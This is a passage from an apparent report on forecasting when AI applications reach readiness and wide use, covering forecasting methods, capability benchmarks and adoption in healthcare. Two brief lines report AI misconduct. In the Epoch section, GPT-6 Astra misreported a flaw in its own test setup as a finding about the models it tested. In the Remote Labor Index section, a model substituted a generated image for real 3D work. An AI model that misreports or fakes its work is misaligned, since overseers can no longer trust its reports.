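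Across all the forecasts, the median error was 36 percent for the S-curves and 38 percent for ARIMA. The mean error was 50 percent for ARIMA but 985 percent for the S-curves, because a few S-curve forecasts were wildly wrong. These failures came mainly from fields that had not yet started growing rapidly. An S-curve must contain a period of rapid growth, and if the data show none, the fitting procedure can place it just after the last observation, so the forecast predicts a boom for which there is no evidence.

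Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over S-curves in general, but their results don't support this when longer records are available. In a smaller test set, they compared forecasts made from the first third of each record with forecasts made from the first two-thirds. With two-thirds of the record, S-curves had a mean error of 35 percent, against 50 percent for ARIMA. S-curves are therefore reasonable for established fields but risky for new ones, which are the usual subject of readiness forecasts.

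### From publication counts to readiness levels

Some researchers have also used these records to estimate the TRL itself. Dastoor, Zhang and Balchanos (2023), in *A Bibliometric Approach to Characterizing Technology Readiness Levels Using Machine Learning*, collected yearly counts of papers, patents, research grants and NASA articles about spin-off products for 31 technologies from 1995 to 2015. They fitted S-curves to estimate how far along each technology was, and trained a model to turn the results into a TRL.

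The model had an R² of about 0.82 on its training data, but only 0.57 on the test data. If the true levels in the test data had a standard deviation of two levels, the model's typical error would be about 1.3 levels. That is accurate enough to tell a laboratory idea from a finished product, but not to tell TRL 6 from TRL 7.

*Predicting Tech Readiness through Bibliometric Analysis using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Jain and Kumar, 2025) sorts technologies into only three classes: low, medium and high readiness. Its best model classified 84.9 percent of technologies correctly, and measures based on publications supplied more than 60 percent of the model's predictive power. But classes this broad are a poor basis for forecasting a deployment date. If "medium" covers TRL 4 to 6, the median time to TRL 9 in the NASA records could be anywhere from 5.4 to 9.8 years.

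An average can also hide failures on particular technologies. Cauthen, Rai and colleagues used publication counts for 22 technologies to train a classifier to decide whether a technology was emerging or growing. Its accuracy averaged 84.6 percent on six other technologies, but on one of them it was 58.3 percent, only slightly better than random guessing.

Patent and publication records can be misleading. *Identifying gaps in automating the assessment of technology readiness levels* examined 15 nanotechnologies and found patents even for those at low readiness levels, contrary to earlier claims, so a patent doesn't show that a technology is nearly ready. Publication counts also depend on the search terms. A search for "clinical decision support" would include decades of software with handwritten rules, while a search for "deep learning in intensive care" would make much the same application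 look new.

*Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026) groups past technologies by how later patents reused them over time, and uses the typical shape of each group instead of fitting a curve chosen in advance. This avoids having to guess a ceiling, but it assumes that a new technology will follow a path that some earlier one took. The method also predicts reuse in patents rather than use by customers.

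Research can grow quickly without much deployment, as it did in intensive care. The number of studies at TRL 3 and 4 rose from 30 in 2017 to 274 in 2023. Such a rise would normally place a technology in its growth stage, when products start to sell, but hardly any of those models had been tried with patients. For a medical application, yearly counts of clinical trials and certified products would be a better guide to first deployment, even though these counts are much smaller.

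## When one general model advances many applications at once

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, serves many categories of application, so a company that improves the model may improve a translation tool and a purchasing agent with the same release. When many applications share a model in this way, it is doubtful that each category matures at its own pace through its own research and products, as forecasting them one at a time assumes. Virtual assistants are a good test of how much this matters, because researchers rated their readiness shortly before such a model changed the field.

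### Virtual assistants before ChatGPT

A virtual assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is software that answers questions and carries out tasks through conversation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated three versions in 2022.

| Generality level | What the assistant handles | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typed questions on one subject, containing words that the system recognises | 9 |
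| 2 | Spoken questions on many subjects, in unrestricted language | 7–9 |
| 3 | Fully open-ended conversation, with user modelling, routine learning and anticipation | 1–3 |

They also estimated how ready assistants had been in earlier decades. In the 1990s, personal computers could recognise speech but not hold a conversation, so they put spoken assistants at TRL 1 to 3. Typed question-answering systems for narrow subjects, such as tourist information, had been demonstrated successfully. In the 2000s, Google launched voice search and IBM developed Watson, which later won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the estimate rose to TRL 3 to 7. Siri, Cortana and the Amazon Echo raised it to TRL 7 to 9 in the 2010s. On the charts, readiness dropped steeply after generality level 1 in 2000 and after level 2 in 2020.

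ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, years before a forecaster extending this history would have expected level 3. Spoken assistants took about twenty years to get from research to finished products, and the same pace would have put open-ended assistants in the early 2040s. The NASA times would have given a date after 2031, since their median from TRL 4 alone is almost ten years. Generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of going on general sale, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

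To their credit, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not extend the history in this way. They wrote that level 3 "may be changing rapidly to higher TRLs", and they thought that assistants able to do many kinds of task could transform society. However, they gave no date, and their reasons were high investment and the spread of level 2 assistants. Investment did matter, but the breakthrough came from models trained to predict text and had little to do with Siri and Alexa.

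The rating may also have been too low. Since 2020, OpenAI had let outside developers use GPT-3, a model that could write about almost any subject. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues knew of GPT-3 and expected assistants to absorb other AI technologies as these matured, but they rated large multi-modal models separately from assistants. A forecaster who looks only at products in one category can easily miss a prototype in another that is about to replace those products.

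### Do today's assistants meet the definition?

The definition of level 3 has four parts, and today's assistants meet some of them better than others.

Open conversation is in routine use, so it is at TRL 9. Current models can also do more than the definition of a level 3 assistant required. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did not expect such an assistant to do complex reasoning or make sophisticated decisions, which they left to expert systems and planning software. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. The definition also mentions irony, emotion and meaningful pauses, and a typed conversation can't show whether an assistant understands a pause.

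Assistants do some user modelling. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to remember details about its users between conversations. But remembering that someone is a vegetarian is easier than working out what they would want in a situation they have never mentioned.

The evidence for routine learning is weaker. Alexa has had a narrow form of it since 2018, when it began offering to turn off lights that a household normally turns off by that hour. Learning how a person usually handles their email, errands and appointments is much harder. Following a schedule the user typed in does not count as learning.

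AI assistants can anticipate users' needs to a limited extent. In 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, which prepares a morning briefing from a user's past chats and, with permission, their email and calendar.

The definition of level 3 doesn't specify how much the assistant must learn. If these limited features are enough, all of level 3 is at about TRL 9. If the assistant has to learn routines across most of a person's life, its TRL is lower, because the least ready essential part sets the rating. Either way, the four parts clearly did not advance together. Open conversation needed only a better language model, while the other parts also needed stored personal data, access to other software and users willing to allow both.

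### How a shared model connects the forecasts

Before general-purpose models, improving a speech recogniser did little for negotiation software. Now many companies build products on a single developer's model. When a better version comes out, each company can switch to it and gain new abilities without doing the research itself. OpenAI, for instance, illustrates the computer skills of its GPT-6 Astra model with examples from game development, electrical engineering and everyday office work.

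The effect extends to robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares systems for controlling robots, including language models that write code to control them. Among 21 language models, the rank correlation between coding skill and robot control was 0.81. By November 2026, language models held the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

General skill only partly explains how well a model controls robots. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes that their developers trained them specifically for it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved greatly on its predecessor in coding but only slightly in robot control. Progress in one category is more likely to spread to others when they share a model, but developers still choose where to put extra work.

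When applications share a general model, an application's own history becomes less useful for predicting its progress. The unchanged ratings of negotiation agents, for example, are little help in forecasting agents built on a model that did not exist in 2022. Forecast errors also become correlated, because someone who underestimates the next model will probably be too pessimistic about every application that uses it.

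#### Ten applications with the same odds

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten applications a 30 percent chance of first deployment by the end of 2028. The expected number deployed by then is three regardless of how correlated the deployments are, but the chance that at least eight are deployed depends heavily on that correlation.

If the applications are independent, the chance that exactly k of them arrive is

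C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k applications out of ten. Adding the results for eight, nine and ten gives about 0.2 percent. If all ten depend on a single advance, and need nothing else, they arrive together or not at all, so the chance is 30 percent.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a good enough model exists in time and, if it does, each application has a separate 60 percent chance of overcoming its own obstacles. Each application still has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent chance overall.

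| How the applications are connected | At least eight arrive | None arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% | 3% |
| Shared model needed, then separate obstacles | 8% | 50% |
| One advance is enough for all ten | 30% | 70% |

A government that planned for about three applications to arrive could therefore be badly unprepared. In the middle case, the most likely outcome by far is that none arrive, but the chance of eight or more arriving is about fifty times as high as it would be if each arrived independently.

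Because the applications share a model, a forecaster should also revise the forecasts for the others when one is deployed or misses the date. In the middle case, one early deployment shows that the shared model is good enough, which raises the chance for each of the others from 30 to 60 percent. If one application misses the date, the chance for each of the others falls to about 17 percent. If the applications were independent, neither event would change the other forecasts.

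### Measuring progress across many kinds of work

A readiness level describes one application, so it doesn't show how quickly the underlying model is improving. Tests that cover many kinds of work can help measure that improvement.

#### Task time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. This length is the human expert's time, and AI agents usually finish much faster.

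As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the model attempt each one several times and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

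In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

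The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon. In the January 2026 version of the test, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every recalculation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

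Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, equal multiples did correspond to roughly equal increases in difficulty, so the problem mainly affects comparisons with older models.

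METR's most useful result for forecasting across categories comes from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compares different kinds of work. Time horizons were similar in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

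This pattern suggests a way to estimate how far one category lags behind another. If one category's horizon is 1/64 as long as another's, it is six doublings behind, because 2⁶ = 64. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of two years. The estimate assumes that both horizons keep growing at the same rate, which would have been a bad assumption for self-driving.

#### Tests of paid work

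The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields and represents over 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

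The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the test came out. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 15.8 percent. That is 38 of the 240 projects, so given chance variation, the rate for similar projects could plausibly be between about 12 and 21 percent. The increase took less than eight months, and stronger models have come out since.

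Human judges are expensive, but replacing them with software gives misleading results. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched the human scores for older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 percent, when human judges had given it 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering the 3D model, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

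The test also shows the limits of time horizons. Models do worse on METR's software tasks when the tasks take people longer, but they were no less successful on the freelance projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate a time horizon for this work. A forecaster shouldn't assume that an application is close just because people can do the job quickly.

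Readiness levels have to be inferred from both kinds of test. Most of METR's tasks are laboratory problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so success on them is evidence for about TRL 3 or 4. The freelance projects are real commissions, but the clients already have their results and nobody depends on the AI's version, so success on them fits TRL 5 better than TRL 7.

### The case for separate forecasts

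Some evidence suggests that categories of applications will remain far apart in readiness even if they share a model. The main obstacles to deployment are physical work, reliability and integration into workplaces.

#### Physical work

Software that controls a robot has to act in time and cope with objects that slip or break. Playground reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one test with real robots. The model takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task, which is far too slow and expensive for tidying a kitchen.

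However, this obstacle is shrinking quickly. On precision tasks, the leading systems made no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leader's odds of outscoring a fixed rival grew 21-fold. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Physical applications are behind, but forecasters can no longer safely assume that they won't benefit from progress in language models.

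#### Reliability

A coding assistant that succeeds only half the time is still useful because the programmer can discard bad results, but software that pays invoices unsupervised needs to be more reliable. On a logistic curve with b equal to 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours and a 99 percent horizon of only 24 minutes. The 80 and 99 percent figures are illustrative. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

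Like benchmark scores, time horizons can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR reported that, on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work falls in the first group could deploy the model at once, while one whose work falls in the second would get nothing from it.

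The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons are far too optimistic about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons projected from a general capability index with figures on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

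These ratios are good evidence against converting a benchmark horizon directly into a deployment date. They are weaker evidence that progress in different categories is unrelated, because they compare tidy tasks with messy ones, mostly within research and software. Performance on messy tasks could lag by years and still improve with each better model.

#### Integration into workplaces

Benchmark tasks usually come with everything the model needs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid digital work, including the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

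The research group Epoch AI tested models in conditions closer to a real workplace by giving them its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A manager would still have sent back every one of those tasks. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing, and it then reported this as a finding about the models.

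Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later test, including those two newer ones, met the standard for employees. But Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Fable 5.1 had crossed the threshold for that task but remained below it for others in the same office.

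General models may also advance more slowly on work that requires judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that software checks automatically, but this is harder for work where a good answer is difficult to define or takes months to recognise.

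#### Where the connection is strongest

The evidence fits the middle row of the table of ten applications better than either extreme. The similar growth rates in METR's comparison and the link between coding and robot control suggest that models improve at many kinds of work together. But applications need different amounts of skill and reliability, so they cross their thresholds at different times.

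Applications that share a general model are probably most likely to advance together up to about TRL 6, where most of the work is showing that the system can do the task. A new model can take several applications through those levels within months, so estimates based on how long older technologies took may be much too long. From TRL 7 onwards, each application's progress depends more on the place where it will be used. A better model doesn't give a hospital new computers or a regulator more staff, though it may help engineers connect the software faster.

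### Forecasting the model and the application separately

A forecaster can allow for this by dividing the forecast into a shared part and a separate part:

1. List the applications that rely on the same kind of model, and state what each needs the model to do and how reliably.
2. Estimate when a model will meet each requirement, using the cross-domain test closest to the actual work.
3. Estimate the remaining steps for each application from comparable past cases, such as earlier medical software for the X-ray reader.
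4. When combining the forecasts, use the same date for the shared advance in every application that needs it.
5. Rate all the applications again when a much better model comes out, including any that have been stuck for years.

Suppose the X-ray reader and the agent that buys office supplies both need a model that makes fewer serious mistakes, and the forecaster expects one in mid-2027. The buying agent then has to connect to a company's purchasing system and complete three months of orders, which might take until early 2028. The X-ray reader needs a hospital trial and a certificate, which might take until 2030. If the model arrives a year late, both dates move back by about a year, but an extra year at the medical regulator delays only the X-ray reader.

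## From first deployment to wide use

The deployment lag, the time from first deployment to wide use, depends largely on the people and organisations that might adopt the system. The X-ray reader could go into daily use in one hospital in 2030 and still be missing from most others in 2040.

### What makes the lag long or short

Adoption can be slow even when someone else pays for it. In July 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a fund to help 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts adopt AI tools for chest scans. Contracting took 4 to 10 months longer than the programme's leaders expected, according to Healthcare in Europe, and 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools in June 2025.

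In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) found that many difficulties lay with the staff and data of the trusts buying the tools. Clinicians were overstretched and knew little about AI, while IT systems, data quality and approval procedures differed between trusts. It helped when neighbouring trusts shared expertise and when someone was assigned to manage the project.

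The length of the lag also depends on how the forecaster defines wide use. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 funded trusts (65 percent) were using the tools, so a forecast that at least half of them would do so within two years would have been correct. But those 43 trusts are only 35 percent of all 124 acute trusts.

New software also has to fit the work around it. In a trial at five NHS trusts, AI picked out abnormal chest X-rays for radiologists to read first, much as the X-ray reader would. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says this sped up the radiologists' reports but did not significantly shorten the time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis. The hospitals had left the rest of the care pathway unchanged. A hospital manager who reads that result has less reason to buy such a tool, even if it sorts X-rays well.

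Running costs matter most when the buyer can't pass them on. American insurers do not pay separately for AI that looks for cancer in mammograms, so clinics either absorb the cost or charge patients extra, according to DenseBreast-info. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports a survey of 215 American breast radiologists in which the cost of implementation was the most commonly named barrier, at 53.3 percent.

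The same survey suggests why trust may not grow automatically with use. Users reported benefits less often than non-users expected them, and disappointed users are unlikely to persuade their colleagues. Among radiologists without the software, 59.3 percent expected it to reduce the number of women called back for more tests, but only 34.7 percent of users reported a reduction. For biopsies, the figures were 36.4 and 9.1 percent.

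Buyers also need to know who is liable if the software harms someone. Utah dealt with this question when it let Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments, operate under relaxed rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. That protects patients, but the company takes on more risk with every new user.

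### Where approval belongs

In regulated fields, the main approval is part of the readiness scale, since a medical product needs its certificate to reach TRL 8. A forecast for TRL 9 based on comparable medical products already includes the wait for the regulator, so the deployment lag shouldn't include it again.

Some permissions belong in the lag because they come after first deployment. A certificate from one country may not be valid in another, and each hospital has its own checks on new software. Insurers may take longer still to decide whether to pay. AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026) describes AI-guided breast screening as advancing faster than coverage policy. If the first customer had to wait for a permission, the readiness forecast already covers it.

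### Acne prescriptions and chatbots

Nolla's app can prescribe topical acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. Physicians check its work less closely as the pilot goes on.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
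| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample of prescriptions | Not stated |

Reports differ on how often the later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews at least weekly, and then a 10 percent sample each month. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

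The pilot's year began on 5 October 2026, so the third stage can't start before the last days of December. Even if none of 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Ruling out rarer harms takes more patients, which is one reason oversight of medical AI loosens slowly. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion must have a physician check its first 250 prescription renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the required rate of agreement with physicians rises from 98 to 99 percent between the two stages.

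The acne pilot is also hard to place on the readiness scale. In the first stage, physicians make the final decision, so the AI only drafts prescriptions. It prescribes by itself from the second stage, but under a 12-month agreement that the state says is not an approval. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may count as a medical device and need federal review, which Utah cannot waive. Without a certificate, the app can't get above level 7 on the Unified AI Readiness Level, even though it has real patients.

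ChatGPT spread under very different conditions. Anyone with a browser could try it without asking a regulator or employer, and without connecting it to other software. A user who got a bad answer could usually ignore it. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu, and OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Even so, 1.2 billion is only about one person in seven worldwide. Growth has also slowed. The number of users grew about eightfold in the two years or so to October 2025, then by about half over the following year. A forecaster who had defined wide use as half the world's population would not yet count this as wide use.

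### After a successful trial

AI-supported mammography has passed a randomized trial, which few medical AI systems have attempted. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women who were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI helped find suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

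Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors discover between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval was an 18 percent increase, which met that requirement. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

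This evidence took nearly five years to collect. The first women joined in April 2021, and the researchers had to wait up to two years after each screening for interval cancers to appear. A better AI model would not have shortened that wait. The software in the trial was several years old when the results came out.

A trial in one country may not be enough for another country to adopt the same use of AI. In November 2026, England started a three-year, £10 million trial of AI in breast cancer screening with nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If a decision to use AI throughout England's screening programme depends on the full results, it is unlikely before about 2030. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't relieve the immediate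 shortage of radiologists.

Many American clinics adopted AI without waiting for trials of this kind. Gao, Windett and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic Clustering and Facility Technological Capacity Associated with Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that 214 of 625 mammography facilities in Texas (34.2 percent) used AI. In the survey of breast radiologists, 47 percent had adopted it and another 11.2 percent planned to.

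The two figures measure different things, since a large clinic counts as one facility but may employ many of the radiologists. Radiologists interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The Texas count relies on public information, so it could miss clinics that don't advertise their AI. If wide use means half of all facilities, Texas is still some way below that, and a single count doesn't show how fast the share is growing.

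Whether a facility uses AI seems to depend more on its existing equipment than on its neighbourhood. Gao and colleagues found that facilities with 3D mammography had about 39 times the odds of using AI as those without it, after adjusting for location and the local population. The true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 297, but the direction is clear. Local income made no clear difference after adjusting for location. A forecaster can therefore get an early idea of the lag by counting how many customers already own the equipment a new system needs.

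Sweden's Karolinska Institutet (2026) describes mammography as a prime example of AI in work with patients. It cites a national list of about 200 AI projects in healthcare, but organisations report their own projects, so the list doesn't give the share of screening units that use AI.

### Will general-purpose AI spread faster?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if the models improve quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting those products. A breakthrough speeds up invention, but safety and the pace of organisational change limit product development and adoption.

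Evidence on safety comes from about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its data included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognised the infection.

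Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to illustrate organisational change. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around production lines. The productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each company, has to learn separately how to use AI.

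Chatbots are the obvious counterexample to slow adoption. Two years after the first mass-market product appeared, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally. In August 2024, AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If 40 percent of workers used it, that is between half an hour and three and a half hours per user in a 40-hour week.

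Those figures are more than two years old, and ChatGPT's weekly users have multiplied since. General-purpose models also remove some of the work of building products. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for translation, where a language model provides most of what developers once had to build. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, agrees that adoption is slow where safety matters but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact.

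Much of the disagreement comes from using different milestones. The 40-year figure for electricity measures the time until productivity rose, not until half of all factories had a motor. Recent healthcare figures support both sides. About two-thirds of the funded NHS trusts were using AI for chest imaging within two years, but diagnoses were no faster in the trial of X-ray sorting. Wide use, defined as a share of possible users, can therefore come decades before the larger economic effects.

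The application matters more to a forecaster than whether it contains a general-purpose model. A lag of a few years is plausible for software that people can try on their own, at low cost and with little risk. If a mistake could injure someone, or if the buyer has to reorganise its work, the forecaster should allow for a lag of ten years or more.

### Rating the customer and the market

Some frameworks rate the conditions for adoption directly. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose Institutional Alignment Readiness, which assesses whether a particular institution is ready to use a particular AI system. It has five dimensions, applied here to a hospital considering the X-ray reader.

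| Dimension | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can authorise the reader, and does it suit the radiologists' routine? |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Can the hospital provide images that represent its own patients? |
| Human oversight capacity | Are there enough radiologists to check the ranking and overrule it? |
| Fiscal sustainability | Who will pay once the trial budget runs out? |
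| Regulatory alignment readiness | May the hospital share images with the supplier? |

The framework grew out of two projects in a large public school system. In one, software estimated children's body measurements from photographs to find pupils who might need a health check. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but gaining access to more schools took more than six months longer because each site needed approvals and coordination. In the other, software looked for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. Before any wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score and a formal route for referring children to specialists.

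Legara and colleagues sort gaps by their consequences rather than calculating a score. An unresolved legal question about sharing data may stop deployment, while a shortage of trained operators may limit it to a pilot. Their only two cases come from one school system, so there is no evidence yet that their assessments predict adoption. A forecaster can still use the questions to list the delays that typical customers will face. If most of the country's hospitals have a gap that would stop deployment, success in one well-prepared hospital is weak evidence that the others will succeed.

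The Commercial Readiness Index rates the market instead. The Australian Renewable Energy Agency developed it to complement the TRL for technologies such as solar power. Its six levels run from a hypothetical commercial proposition, through small trials and competition between suppliers, to a "bankable asset class" that investors consider routine. The acne app is probably at level 2, a small commercial trial, while chatbots have reached level 5, where suppliers compete for a mass market.

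The index's top level suits solar farms, which need large loans, better than software rented by the month. The index also contains no dates. It is mainly useful here for showing that two systems at TRL 9 can differ greatly in how widely they are used.

### Adding the lag to the forecast

A forecaster should treat the deployment lag as a second distribution and add it to the time until first deployment. Adding the medians of two skewed distributions usually gives too early a date, as it does with the steps from TRL 6 to TRL 9.

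Suppose the X-ray reader is equally likely to reach first deployment in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 15 years, and the lag is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 7 or 14 years. The medians, 4 and 3, add up to 7. The table shows all 25 possible totals.

| First deployment after | Lag of 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 7 years | 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
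| 4 years | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| 8 years | 9 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 22 |
| 15 years | 16 | 17 | 18 | 22 | 29 |

If the two times are unrelated, all 25 totals are equally likely and their median is 10 years. The chance of wide use within 7 years is only 9 in 25, or 36 percent, because a long delay in either period is enough to make the total long.

With more realistic distributions, a computer can do the same thing by simulation:

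1. Draw a time to first deployment from the readiness forecast.
2. Draw a deployment lag from the times that comparable products took.
3. Add the two and record the total.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, then read off the median and the range.

The time to first deployment and the lag from there to wide use may be related, since a cautious profession could delay adoption at the first hospital and at all the later ones. In the extreme case, the shortest time always goes with the shortest lag, and so on up to the longest. The totals are then 2, 4, 7, 15 and 29 years. Their median is 7, but the chance of waiting more than 20 years is 20 percent, up from 12 percent when the two are independent. A forecaster who expects such a link should sample the two jointly.

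The forecast also has to account for products that stall after first deployment, in the same way it accounts for technologies that never reach TRL 9. If 30 percent of comparable products stalled, the 36 percent chance above falls to about 25 percent.

### When deployment goes backwards

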